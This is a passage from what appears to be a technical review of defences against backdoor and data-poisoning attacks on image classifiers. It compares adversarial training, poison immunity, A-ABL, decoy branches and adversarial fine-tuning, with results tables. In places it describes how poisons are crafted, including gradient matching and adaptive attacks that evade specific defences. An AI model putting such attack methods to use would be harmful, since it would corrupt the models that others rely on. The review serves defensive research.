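Adversarial training can also suppress triggers that exceed its perturbation budget. With a budget of 8/255, it suppressed the blended overlay with α = 0.1, which can change a pixel value by up to 25.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. Part of the reason may be that few pixels change by that much. If the values in the image and the pattern were independent and spread evenly from 0 to 255, the average change would be 8.5, close to the budget of 8. But Gao and colleagues suppressed an overlay of the same strength with a budget of only 4/255, less than half of that average, so adversarial training can stop a trigger even when its budget is too small to erase it.

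Zhao and Wressnegger suggest that the difference depends on how easily a small change to the image can stop the trigger from working. They trained ordinary networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 data, then attacked the triggered images using five gradient steps and a budget of 2/255. The attack easily moved images with overlays or warps out of the target class, but images with fixed patches stayed in that class even when the attack took more steps.

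An attack of this kind only has to push the image across the boundary to another class, and it can leave the pattern almost intact. Zhao and Wressnegger argue that a subtle trigger is entangled with the image's ordinary features, so a small change can disrupt its effect. A patch affects the network so strongly that the image's own features hardly matter.

During adversarial training, the search keeps finding image changes that cancel a fragile trigger, so the network can't easily use the trigger to fit the false labels. In one run, about a tenth of the training images carried an overlay, and the loss on these images stayed high while the network learned the clean ones.

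Zhao and Wressnegger also sorted their training sets by how well each image withstood the small attack. On CIFAR-10, their figures imply that at least 97% of the images with patches or stripes were resistant, and at least 90% of those with overlays or warps were fragile. This matches the results of adversarial training, which suppressed the overlays and warps but not the patches and stripes.

Fragility predicted suppression less well on the other datasets. Roughly three quarters of the traffic signs with an overlay that varied between images counted as resistant, as did about five sixths of the Tiny-ImageNet pictures with a blended overlay, yet adversarial training suppressed both backdoors. The test for resistance used budgets of only 2/255 and 1/255, while training used 8/255, so a stronger attack might have shown that these triggers were fragile too. Fragility predicts suppression better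 than trigger size does, but it has to be measured with changes as strong as those in training.

### Why moving pixels may break a patch

Spatial adversarial training can suppress patch triggers that survive small changes to their pixel values. Gao and colleagues conjecture that moving the pixels distorts the trigger so much that the network stops responding to it.

Spatial training may suppress a checkerboard trigger because small distortions can turn it grey. If a distortion shifts the pattern by half a pixel, each new pixel inside it mixes a black neighbour with a white one, giving a value of about 128. Making the same change directly to the pixel values would take a budget 16 times as large as 8/255. The same shift changes a smooth overlay very little because neighbouring pixels are almost the same, which would explain why spatial training failed against the faint wave pattern. Spatial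 training can directly counteract the warp used in *WaNet* because that warp also moves pixels.

*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) argues that, once a model is trained, transforming a test image changes the trigger's position and appearance and may stop it from activating the backdoor. Changing the position alone is probably not enough if the attacker prepares for it, since the backdoor that Weng and colleagues planted survived per-pixel adversarial training even when the patch was placed in random corners.

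### Whether a backdoor differs from a natural feature

If a trigger is a useful feature, a training procedure may have no way to tell it from a legitimate one. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no defence can make this distinction without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the network more likely to classify it as a cat. The poisoned pictures were fairly realistic and their labels were still correct, so it is unclear why a defence should reject them.

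Clean datasets contain such features too. Khaddaj and colleagues could make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball" by adding a tennis ball to the picture, and they cite earlier work in which antlers made CIFAR-10 networks more likely to predict "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that ordinary networks trained on clean data contain natural counterparts of most planted backdoors.

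By this argument, adversarial training must also rest on the assumption that the changes made in training cancel the trigger but leave the object recognisable. This assumption fails for the hat trigger, because a hat remains visible after small per-pixel changes or slight movements, just as a cat's ears do.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define the strength of a feature as

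s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the network's average score on images with the feature when k of the training images contain it. For a strong feature, one more example makes a large difference. A working backdoor must be strong at some value of k, because the score is low without poisoned images and high with all of them.

To test this, they trained 100,000 small networks for each of eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, usually on a random half of the images. In seven versions, a randomly chosen poisoned image had a higher estimated strength than a randomly chosen clean one at least 97% of the time.

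In the remaining version, with false labels on 5% of the images, the figure was only 60.9%. Half of the dataset already contained so many poisoned images that adding more made no difference, and the measured strength was close to zero. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on 30% of the images instead, the figure rose to 99.34%.

They then searched for the highest-scoring images without using any information about which were poisoned, removed them, and trained again. Accuracy on triggered images was above 83% in all eight cases, whereas before the removal it had been as low as 10.67%. The method takes a lot of computation because it trains so many networks, and it will remove the wrong images if some natural feature is stronger than the trigger.

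### Triggers that arise during training

Adversarial training may also create something like a backdoor by itself. One example is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks suddenly loses nearly all resistance to anything but FGSM. Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using one-step attacks with a perturbation budget of 16/255. After catastrophic overfitting, it classified 76.62% of FGSM-altered images correctly but none of those altered by ten-step PGD.

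One explanation is that the alterations reveal the label. FGSM uses the correct label to compute each alteration. If the alterations of all cat pictures share a pattern, the network can learn to predict "cat" from that pattern without becoming robust. The pattern then works like a trigger, although nobody planted it.

To test this, Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the alterations for each class and added a loss term that discouraged new alterations from resembling that average. This prevented the collapse, and the network's final accuracy was 33.99% under ten-step PGD and 14.76% under AutoAttack. The term also prevented the collapse on CIFAR-100, with a second network design and with another one-step method. Fine-tuning on clean images, a technique for removing backdoors, could also end a collapse, but the collapse tended to return when adversarial training resumed.

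These results fit the explanation but do not establish it. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier papers attributed the collapse to a lack of variety in the training attacks, so a term that pushes alterations away from their average may help simply by making them more varied. They also found that alterations within a class were less alike in one-step training than in PGD training, which is not what we would expect if the alterations shared a trigger, but they argue that the network's predictions within a class were still more uniform.

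The comparison with a backdoor is also loose, because a planted trigger usually sends images from many classes to one target, while these patterns accompany the correct class. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe catastrophic overfitting as a weaker form of what happens with unlearnable data.

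## Do training methods built for poisoned data work better?

Training methods designed for poisoned data stop a wider range of backdoors than plain adversarial training. The best cut average attack success on CIFAR-10 to 3% or less. But most of the evidence comes from the inventors' own tests, and few of the attacks in those tests were designed with the defence in mind.

### Simulating the poisoning during training

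Plain adversarial training prepares a network for an attacker who alters test images. Geiping and colleagues built a simulated poisoning attack into every training step to prepare the network for an attacker who alters training images instead. They call this method poison immunity.

They designed it mainly against targeted poisoning, an attack that needs no trigger. The attacker picks one test image, such as a particular photograph of a cat, and slightly alters some training images so that the trained network misclassifies that photograph. The attacker's problem is

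min over x_p of L(θ(x_p), x_t, y_a)

where x_p are the altered training images, θ(x_p) are the parameters that result from training on them, x_t is the chosen photograph and y_a is the wrong label. An exact solution would require retraining the network for every candidate alteration. An attack called gradient matching avoids this. It alters the training images until the gradient they produce points in the same direction as the gradient that would teach the network the wrong label for x_t. Each ordinary training step on those images then also moves the network towards the attacker's goal.

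Poison immunity runs a short version of this attack on every batch. With a batch of 128 images and the recommended settings, the program does the following:

1. Split the batch at random into about 96 images that play the poison and 32 that play the attacker's targets.
2. Take the most common label among the 96 as the wrong label for the 32.
3. Alter the 96 with five steps of gradient matching, so that training on them would push the 32 towards the wrong label.
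4. Put all 128 images back together with their original labels and update the parameters.

A real attacker runs about 250 steps on a substitute network. The defender needs far fewer steps to simulate the attack because the simulation can use the network being trained.

On CIFAR-10, the gradient matching attack succeeded in 90% of trials against ordinary training and in none against poison immunity. With poison immunity, clean accuracy fell from 92.01% to 88.32%, and training took about 16 times as long. There were only 20 trials, so the true success rate may not be zero. An attack that succeeds 14% of the time would still fail all 20 trials about 5% of the time.

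Training against gradient matching also helped against other poisoning attacks. The success rate of MetaPoison, which simulates several steps of the victim's training, fell from 69.5% to 10%. For a backdoor attack whose patch appears only at test time, the rate fell from 55.6% to 3.3% when the defender retrained only the last layer. Geiping and colleagues plotted the networks' internal features to see why. The defended network classified poisoned images near the target as the target's true class, despite their different labels in the training set.

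The protection from poison immunity depends on how much of each training batch is used as simulated poison. Bullseye Polytope, an attack that surrounds the target image with poisoned images in the network's feature space, succeeded 90% of the time when a quarter of the batch was used this way, 70% with half and 10% with three quarters. Per-pixel adversarial training at 8/255 lowered the success rate slightly further, to 5%, but its clean accuracy was 77.8%, against 88.6% for poison immunity. Two filtering methods stopped the attack in every trial and kept accuracy above 91%. However, Geiping and colleagues gave these methods the exact number of images to remove, which a real defender would not know.

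### Pasted patches and blended images

To apply the same idea to patch backdoors, the defender has to add patches during training without knowing the attacker's pattern. Geiping and colleagues put a 4×4 patch on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, all from the target class, and compared several kinds of practice patch. The attacker's patch was either a noisy checkerboard or the logo of the Firefox web browser:

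| Training | Attack success, checkerboard | Attack success, logo | Clean accuracy (checkerboard test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.9% | 79.7% | 91.8% |
| Random noise patches | 29.8% | 66.1% | 92.0% |
| Large random noise patches | 33.9% | 54.5% | 88.9% |
| Optimised patches | 62.7% | 79.9% | 91.8% |
| Patches cut from other training images | 25.8% | 25.6% | 91.4% |

Noise patches helped mainly against the checkerboard trigger, which resembles noise. Pieces of other photographs worked about equally well against both triggers and added almost nothing to the training time. Optimising the patch to be as harmful as possible took about six hours instead of 17 minutes and barely helped.

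Rao and colleagues found the opposite for patches that an attacker designs after training. On CIFAR-10, random patches gave almost no protection and optimised ones gave the most. One likely reason is that a patch designed after training exploits the network's worst weakness, so the defender has to train on worst-case patches, whereas a planted trigger can be any pattern. A network trained on many images with fragments of other classes pasted in may learn not to base the label on one small region.

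Pasting in pieces of other images is a standard training technique called CutMix. Mixup, which blends two whole images, corresponds to defending against an attacker who faintly superimposes the target image on the poisoned ones. Cutout, which covers part of each image with a grey square, corresponds to defending against a plain grey patch. Geiping and colleagues describe these techniques as special cases of poison immunity. The correspondence applies only to the images, because standard mixup and CutMix also mix the labels.

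The comparison explains why these low-compute techniques give some protection, but CutMix still left the backdoor working on a quarter of the test images. The poisoned training images all came from the target class, so the result may not hold when patched images have false labels.

### Combining per-pixel and spatial changes

Per-pixel adversarial training suppresses most overlays, and spatial training suppresses patches, at least at low poisoning rates. A defender who does not know the trigger can combine the two, which Gao and colleagues call composite adversarial training. During training, the program searches for harmful changes to pixel values, up to 2/255, and harmful movements of pixels, up to their smallest spatial budget of 0.025.

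They tested it on seven triggers, poisoning 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images for the patches and 5% for the overlays and the warp. On CIFAR-100 the rates were 0.5% for patches, 3% for overlays and 5% for the warp. Each cell gives attack success after ordinary training, followed by the rate after composite training:

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 checkerboard | 100.00% → 2.60% | 99.72% → 1.61% |
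| 2×2 checkerboard | 100.00% → 1.83% | 99.65% → 0.57% |
| 2×2 random patch | 98.54% → 1.40% | 96.45% → 0.46% |
| Clean-label pattern in four corners | 88.64% → 0.18% | 98.71% → 0.04% |
| Hello Kitty overlay | 98.47% → 3.74% | 94.45% → 6.69% |
| Random overlay | 100.00% → 5.48% | 99.91% → 22.88% |
| Warp | 95.04% → 1.82% | 96.03% → 5.94% |
| Average | 97.24% → 2.44% | 97.85% → 5.46% |

The defense lowers accuracy on clean images from 94.4% to 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.9% to 56.2% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the defended network makes more than three times as many errors on clean images as an undefended one.

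The CIFAR-100 results are also weaker than they look. On CIFAR-10, ordinary errors alone would send about 2% of triggered images to the target class, so composite training removed most of the backdoors almost completely. On CIFAR-100, it greatly weakened the random overlay, Hello Kitty overlay and warp backdoors but did not remove them. Errors on CIFAR-100 are spread over 99 wrong classes, so they would send only about 0.4% of triggered images to the target class. The random overlay's rate of 22.88% is more than 50 times that, and the other two rates are more than ten times that.

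To stop patch attacks, the combination must include spatial changes. As long as it did, replacing the per-pixel limit with an L2 limit, or with a limit on perceptual difference as measured by a neural network, gave similar results. Per-pixel and perceptual changes without spatial ones failed against both patch attacks in the comparison.

Gao and colleagues tested composite training only with patches on at most 1% of the images. Per-pixel training protects less against patches as the poisoning rate rises, so composite training may also work less well on a heavily poisoned dataset.

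### Removing the resistant images first

Zhao and Wressnegger worked at the 10% rate, where patches defeat adversarial training. Their method, A-ABL, uses the fact that images with patches are unusually hard to move out of the target class, while overlays and warps are fragile. It has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary network on all the data for 20 passes. This network learns the backdoor.
2. Attack every training image with five small gradient steps, within a budget of 2/255. Most clean images change class. Remove the images that resist, using a threshold that the program sets by finding the best division between low and high losses.
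3. Train a new network on the remaining images with ordinary PGD adversarial training at 8/255.

The removal does not have to catch every poisoned image. On CIFAR-10, it cut the share of images with a simple patch from 10% to 0.13% while keeping 82% of the dataset. It removed almost none of the images with a blended overlay, which made up 10.04% of the remaining data, but adversarial training suppresses that overlay.

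Each stage fails without the other. When Zhao and Wressnegger trained an ordinary network on the remaining images, the overlay worked 99.95% of the time and stripes that differ between images worked 99.93% of the time, although the removal had left only about 130 images with stripes. Adversarial training in the last stage reduced these rates to 2.59% and 6.88%.

Seven attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 3.0% of the time on average against A-ABL, compared with 59.2% against plain adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 82.9% with A-ABL and 83.4% with plain adversarial training, so the removal stage stopped the patches while lowering accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points. The final network also kept 47% accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255. Results were similar with three other network designs, where no attack succeeded more than 7.73% of the time.

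The removal can discard many good images. On a clean set of German traffic signs, it kept only 49% of the data, although clean accuracy was still 87.4%, compared with 89.3% for plain adversarial training. The method also worked less well when the attacker poisoned 20% of CIFAR-10 with the warp. For every poisoned image, this attack also warps two others at random and keeps their correct labels, so it altered 60% of the training set. The attack succeeded 14.3% of the time, and clean accuracy fell to 72.2%.

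### Isolating suspect images without adversarial training

Several defences avoid the drop in accuracy that adversarial training causes by separating suspect images from the rest. Networks often learn a trigger sooner than they learn real objects, so Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL, 2021) sets aside the images whose loss falls fastest early in training. Later it trains the network to raise the loss on those images, to break the link between trigger and label. DBD (2022) first learns image features without using the labels, so that a false label cannot shape them, and then relies on the images whose labels look most credible.

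Zhao and Wressnegger compared both with A-ABL and two other methods. D-ST sorts the images into clean, suspicious and poisoned groups, and CBD uses ideas from causal inference to keep the network from learning the path from trigger to label. None of these methods needs trusted clean images. The table gives the results over the same seven attacks:

| Defence | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Average attack success, CIFAR-10 | Worst, CIFAR-10 | Worst, traffic signs | Worst, Tiny-ImageNet |
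|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 88.5% | 11.2% | 55.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| DBD | 90.1% | 61.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| D-ST | 91.4% | 25.4% | 99.7% | 67.3% | 97.6% |
| CBD | 90.1% | 16.4% | 69.1% | 99.4% | 17.5% |
| A-ABL | 82.9% | 3.0% | 6.9% | 3.3% | 5.3% |

The isolation methods kept six to nine percentage points more clean accuracy than A-ABL on CIFAR-10, but each failed completely or almost completely against at least one trigger. The worst case matters most to a defender who does not know which trigger to expect. Adding adversarial training can fix such a failure. The warping trigger succeeded 99.7% of the time against D-ST on CIFAR-10, but PGD training on D-ST's clean and suspicious groups reduced this to 3.65%, with 81.1% clean accuracy.

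These comparisons depend heavily on who runs them. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, also tested ABL and DBD with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, again poisoning 10% of the images. The attack success rates in the two studies were:

| Defence and trigger | Zhao–Wressnegger rerun, 2024 | Zhu group's rerun, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ABL, simple patch | 0.37% | 0.70% |
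| ABL, overlay | 6.59% | 7.04% |
| ABL, trigger that differs between images | 6.32% | 94.21% |
| ABL, warp | 55.81% | 19.93% |
| DBD, simple patch | 30.59% | 3.06% |
| DBD, overlay | 99.91% | 3.78% |
| DBD, trigger that differs between images | 82.15% | 17.56% |
| DBD, warp | 15.27% | 0.11% |

One team found that DBD failed completely against the overlay, while the other found that it worked almost completely. Details of the triggers or the training may explain the gap, but neither study alone is enough to judge how well DBD works. Each team was also comparing rival methods with a new one of its own.

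ABL did much worse in a third rerun, by Gao and colleagues, where the 3×3 patch still succeeded 94.28% of the time. They had poisoned 1% of the images instead of 10%, which probably matters. In training curves from Zhao and Wressnegger, the loss on patched images fell visibly faster than on clean ones when 10% of the images were poisoned. At 1%, the difference disappeared, so ABL could not use it to pick out the patched images. The rate cannot be the whole explanation, because on CIFAR-100 ABL stopped the same patch completely with only 0.5% of the images poisoned.

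Zhu and colleagues attach a small side branch to the network, running directly from the input to the final classifier, and train both together without sorting the images. The branch is meant to learn the backdoor so that the main network does not. It has only a few layers, so it learns simple patterns such as triggers more readily than complex objects. After training, the defender deletes the branch, which also removes the backdoor if the method has worked.

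During training, the combined prediction is a weighted average:

P(x) = w_o · P_o(x) + w_h · P_h(x), with w_o = E_o / (E_o + E_h) and w_h = 1 − w_o

P_o is the main network's prediction, P_h is the decoy's, and E_o and E_h are their entropies, which are high when a prediction is uncertain. The less certain of the two therefore gets more weight. If the decoy quickly learns some easy clean images, the main network can still learn them too. With fixed equal weights, the defence stopped a patch backdoor but left clean accuracy at 82.2%, because some of what was learned from clean images stayed in the decoy.

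The weighting alone would also let the main network learn the trigger, so four extra loss terms prevent this. Two push the main network and the decoy towards different features and different predictions for the same image. A third keeps the decoy learning in the direction it took in the previous pass, and the fourth keeps the main network and the decoy from moving towards each other's earlier features. Five attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 90.8% of the time on average without these terms and 0.48% with all four.

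This method has the best reported results of any here. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average success rate of ten attacks fell from 94.5% to 0.44%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 93.4%. On CIFAR-100, the success rate of five attacks fell from 96.2% to 0.01%, and accuracy dropped by less than one point. The method also stopped a patch backdoor when Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on ImageNet. In a timing test with a small network, it took 27% longer than ordinary training, while DBD took 13 times as long.

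But the defence is sensitive to the size of the decoy. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, the standard two-block decoy held the warping attack's success rate to 1.33%. The rate was 81.71% with one block, 80.41% with three, and 81.41% with two blocks but no attention mechanism. A trigger that differs between images gave a similar pattern. Zhu and colleagues give a rule for choosing the size from the network's design, and it worked on the networks they tried. They also suggest adjusting the decoy for new attacks, but a defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure the attack's success rate to check whether an adjustment helped.

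The very low success rates also suggest that the main network still reacts to the trigger, by avoiding the target class. A clean network with 94% accuracy would send roughly 0.7% of triggered images to the target class by ordinary error, if its errors were spread evenly. With the decoy defence, the rate for simple patches and overlays was 0.00%. The training method encourages this avoidance because it rewards the main network for disagreeing with the decoy. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, the main network put a triggered image into a class that was neither the target nor the correct answer, with almost complete certainty. Their two measures, clean accuracy and attack success, would not detect this. An attacker who only wants the network to be wrong might still succeed, and accuracy on triggered images would show how often.

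### Limiting the influence of each image

Differentially private training comes from research on privacy, where the aim is to prevent a trained model from revealing whether any one person's data was in the training set. The same property should limit what a poisoned image can do. For a batch of B images, the program computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each image, shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, and adds random noise before updating the parameters:

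update direction = (1/B) · [ Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ]

This method requires no clean data and no assumption about the trigger, but it has protected poorly and reduced accuracy more than any other method here. Gao and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 75.5% on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy of 70.7%. On CIFAR-100, attacks succeeded 48.0% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 23.2%. In the patch tests by Geiping and colleagues, the method lowered the checkerboard trigger's success rate from 69.9% to 50.2% but raised the logo's from 79.7% to 94.4%.

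This is probably because a backdoor does not depend on any single image. If 5% of the data is poisoned, a batch of 128 contains about six images with the same trigger and the same label. Shortening each gradient limits what one image can contribute, but the six still move the parameters in a similar direction. The gradients of varied clean images, by contrast, partly cancel out. More noise could hide the poisoned images' shared effect, but also much of what the network needs to learn from clean images.

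### Attacks that take the defence into account

Gao and colleagues tried to build an adaptive attack against adversarial training. They chose 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, all from the target class, and searched for small changes that would make an adversarially trained network respond to a trigger shown only at test time. The search used gradient matching over 250 steps, and they retrained the substitute network adversarially along the way. Success rates were:

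| Largest change to a poisoned image | Ordinary training | Per-pixel training at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.66% | 2.79% |
| 8/255 | 25.10% | 2.67% |
| 16/255 | 48.68% | 2.49% |

The attack failed against adversarial training, but this was a weak test because the attack also failed more than half the time against an undefended network. Gao and colleagues suspect that the search problem was too hard for their method to solve. If so, the failure is little evidence that the defence works. They also aimed the attack only at per-pixel training, not at spatial or composite training, and tried only one family of attacks, those with correct labels and a hidden trigger.

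Simpler attacks do better than the one that failed. Visible patches with false labels on 10% of the images still work after adversarial training, as does the Grond attack, so that attack's failure is no reason to trust per-pixel training. Composite training still needs its own test against an adaptive attack.

Geiping and colleagues gave their attacker more useful knowledge. The attacker retrained the substitute network with the same defence and settings before computing the poisoned images, and when the defender only fine-tuned an existing network, the attacker had that exact one. The researchers also tried running the defence while optimising the poison, but this weakened the attack. Gradient matching succeeds in 90% of trials against an undefended network, so its failure against this defence is better evidence than the result for per-pixel training. The evidence mainly covers targeted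 poisoning, and the patch tests used fixed patterns that nobody had optimised against CutMix.

Zhu and colleagues tested their own decoy method against three adaptive attacks. In each, they trained a substitute network while optimising a separate faint trigger, within 8/255, for every poisoned image. The first attack made the network less certain about poisoned images, so that it would learn them more slowly. The second kept the decoy from learning the trigger. The third made the features of poisoned images resemble those of clean ones. The attacks succeeded 99.99%, 99.84% and 80.84% of the time without the defence, and 0%, 0.01% and 1.90% of the time with it.

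Zhu and colleagues suggest that the optimised triggers lose their effect when a network starts training again from new random parameters. If so, an ordinary network trained afresh on the same poisoned images might also have resisted the attacks, which would mean the decoy contributed little. They don't report this comparison, which would settle the matter. Their tests of decoy size point to a more promising attack, since the warp and the trigger that differs between images already defeat decoys that are slightly too small or too large.

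Attackers had found ways around some of the simpler defences before poison immunity appeared. Geiping and colleagues report that gradient matching worked against both data augmentation and differentially private training once its designers adapted it. They also cite 2020 work by Veldanda and Garg, who attacked differentially private training by applying its gradient changes while computing the poison.

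Zhao and Wressnegger tested A-ABL on seven existing attacks, none of them designed to defeat it. An attacker who knew the method would look for a trigger that an ordinary network barely learns but an adversarially trained one learns well. The first network would then provide little evidence for removing the poisoned images, and the network trained in the last stage would learn the backdoor. The weak clean-label patches of Weng and colleagues are close to this kind of trigger, because they became far more effective after adversarial training. The A-ABL tests used the much stronger clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues, so they do not show whether the removal stage would catch the weaker patches.

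## Can adversarial fine-tuning remove a backdoor from a trained model?

Adversarial fine-tuning can make a planted trigger almost useless, often with only a few thousand clean images, but a defender cannot be sure the backdoor is gone. The method suits someone who receives a trained network, knows neither the trigger nor the target class, and cannot retrain it from scratch.

### Where small changes lead in a backdoored network

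Adversarial examples for a network without a backdoor are spread roughly evenly across the wrong classes. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, found that backdoored networks put many of them in the backdoor's target class, even though the search for these examples used neither the trigger nor the target. For one CIFAR-10 network the share was more than 40%, compared with about 11% for an even spread over the nine wrong classes. Other target classes, datasets and types of trigger gave similar results.

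Niu and colleagues suspect that planting a backdoor creates neurons that respond strongly to the trigger, and that the search tends to activate these neurons. They measured the distance between images using the features the network computes just before its final layer. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between an altered image and the same image with the trigger was 0.75 to 0.97, depending on the attack. The distance to an adversarial example computed on a clean network was 1.60 to 2.64.

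They also proved a version of this for a linear classifier. Suppose that ℓ training images carry an added pattern P, that there are K classes, and that the classifier separates the clean images by a margin τ. Under some further conditions on the margin and the perturbation budget, the part of the adversarial change r that lies along the trigger, written r_P, satisfies

|r_P| / |r| ≥ (√2 − 1)·a / √( (√2 − 1)²·a² + (a + c)² ), with a = ℓ·|P|² and c = √2·K/(e^τ + K)

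Adding poisoned images or strengthening the trigger increases *a* and raises the bound, but never above about 0.38. The theorem therefore guarantees that the change has a substantial component along the trigger, but not that the two look alike.

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, found that the pattern depends heavily on the dataset and the trigger. They took ready-made backdoored transformers, ran five steps of PGD at 8/255 on clean images, and counted how many of 3,200 images ended up in the target class. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the shares were:

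| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple patch (BadNets) | 19.6% | 7.6% | not tested |
| Computed patch (Trojan) | 17.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| Blended overlay | 19.5% | 0.2% | not tested |
| Faint pattern that differs between images (SSBA) | 15.9% | 0.1% | 69.5% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 37.6% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| Reduced colour depth (BPP) | 20.5% | 41.5% | not tested |

If PGD sent images evenly to all the wrong classes, the target class would receive about 11% of them on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the target class received more than that with every trigger, but only the warp came close to the share that Niu and colleagues reported. On CIFAR-100 it received almost no images with the overlay or the computed patch. With the simple patch it received more than an even share, but some classes unrelated to the backdoor received similar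 numbers, so a defender could not have picked out the target class from these counts.

The results also vary a lot between networks. SSBA's target class received 2 of the 3,200 images on CIFAR-100 and 2,224 on Tiny-ImageNet. For reduced colour depth on CIFAR-10, the target class received 32% of the images with 1% of the data poisoned, 59% with 5% and 21% with 10%, which is hard to explain by the poisoning rate alone.

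An image can land in the target class without activating the backdoor, so Karayalçin and colleagues also looked inside the networks. For each layer they computed the average difference between the network's activations with and without the trigger:

r = average of (activations with trigger − activations without trigger)

They then removed this direction from the network's weights, using W_new = W − r̂r̂ᵀW, where r̂ is the direction from the most representative layer. Across 33 networks, average attack success fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Most of the backdoor's effect therefore depends on this direction. A defender cannot repair a network this way, because computing r requires the trigger.

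The cosine similarity between the changes that PGD and the trigger make to the activations is 1 if both point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. In a middle layer of the CIFAR-100 networks, the similarity for images that reached the target class was 0.84 for reduced colour depth and 0.72 for the warp. For the simple patch it was 0.08, the same as for images that went to other classes. Small changes can therefore imitate some faint triggers, but not a bold patch.

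Adversarial perturbations can weaken a backdoor. When Karayalçin and colleagues ran 15 steps of PGD on images that already carried a trigger, between 20% and 50% of the images returned to their original class. In the later layers, the resulting change pointed away from the backdoor direction for every type of trigger. Zhao and Wressnegger found that patched images stayed in the target class under attack, but they used convolutional networks and a perturbation budget of 2/255, a quarter of Karayalçin and colleagues' budget.

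### How the repair works

The simplest version of the repair, which Niu and colleagues call adversarial fine-tuning, needs a small set of clean images with correct labels. They used 5% of the training data, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. The defender does the following:

1. For each clean image, search for the small change that most raises the backdoored network's loss.
2. Fine-tune the network on the altered images, keeping their correct labels.
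3. Fine-tune it again on the unaltered images to recover clean accuracy.

If the altered images have features similar to those of triggered images, fine-tuning trains the network on trigger-like features in pictures from every class, each with its true label. Associating those features with the target class then no longer lowers the loss.

This also explains why adversarial fine-tuning can remove a patch backdoor that survives adversarial training from scratch. In the experiments on poisoned data, every pass through the training set trained the network again on the real trigger with the attacker's label. Fine-tuning on clean data does not reinforce that association.

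Clean data may not be available, so Niu and colleagues also designed a longer procedure, progressive unified defence (PUD), that starts from a partly poisoned set. In their tests this was a random 10% of the training data. The defender first removes suspicious images with SPECTRE, an existing filter that looks for statistical outliers, and then repeats these steps:

1. Fine-tune the network on adversarially altered images, then on unaltered ones, as above.
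2. Average the network's parameters with those from earlier rounds. The averaged network serves as the repaired model.
3. Give each remaining image to both the original network and the repaired one, and remove the images on which their outputs differ most. A poisoned image should get the target label from the first and its true label from the second.
4. Run SPECTRE again on what is left.
5. Train the network to raise its loss on the removed images, so that it unlearns the link between trigger and target.

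When 500 images in the set were poisoned with a simple patch, SPECTRE alone found 488 of them, comparing predictions found 455, and combining the two methods found 499. As the backdoor fades, the fine-tuning turns into ordinary adversarial training, so the network also becomes more robust to new adversarial examples.

Other methods also use adversarial searches. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) perturbs the network's weights instead of the image to find the neurons behind the backdoor, then prunes them. Implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning (I-BAU) searches for a harmful perturbation shared by many images and trains the network to ignore it. Shared adversarial unlearning (Wei et al., 2023) makes the network unlearn adversarial examples that mislead both the backdoored network and the one being repaired.

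Niu and colleagues compared several of these methods on ResNet-18 networks, using five attacks: a simple patch, an overlay, a wave pattern, a trigger that differs between images, and a warp. PUD had the partly poisoned data described above, and the other methods had clean data equal to 5% of the training set. The averages below come from their individual results. The last column covers ten classes of ImageNet:

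| Repair | Average clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Average attack success, CIFAR-10 | Worst attack success, CIFAR-10 | Worst attack success, ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.6% | 8.7% | 12.8% | 95.8% |
| I-BAU | 89.0% | 7.9% | 16.6% | 55.8% |
| ANP | 92.9% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 3.9% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 93.8% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
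| PUD | 92.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 1.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images already removed most of the backdoor's effect on CIFAR-10, so we can learn little from those results about what the adversarial images add. The ImageNet subset is a better test, because a simple patch still worked 95.8% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. After adversarial fine-tuning, it worked only 1.7% of the time.

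Niu and colleagues overstate their method's lead over earlier defences. They write that adversarial fine-tuning beats every earlier defence except in one case, but in their CIFAR-10 results ANP did slightly better against the wave pattern, with an attack success rate of 1.27% compared with 1.39%. The average difference between the two methods is a third of a percentage point. I-BAU did much worse on CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset but kept every attack's success rate below 5% on traffic signs, so its ranking depends on the dataset.

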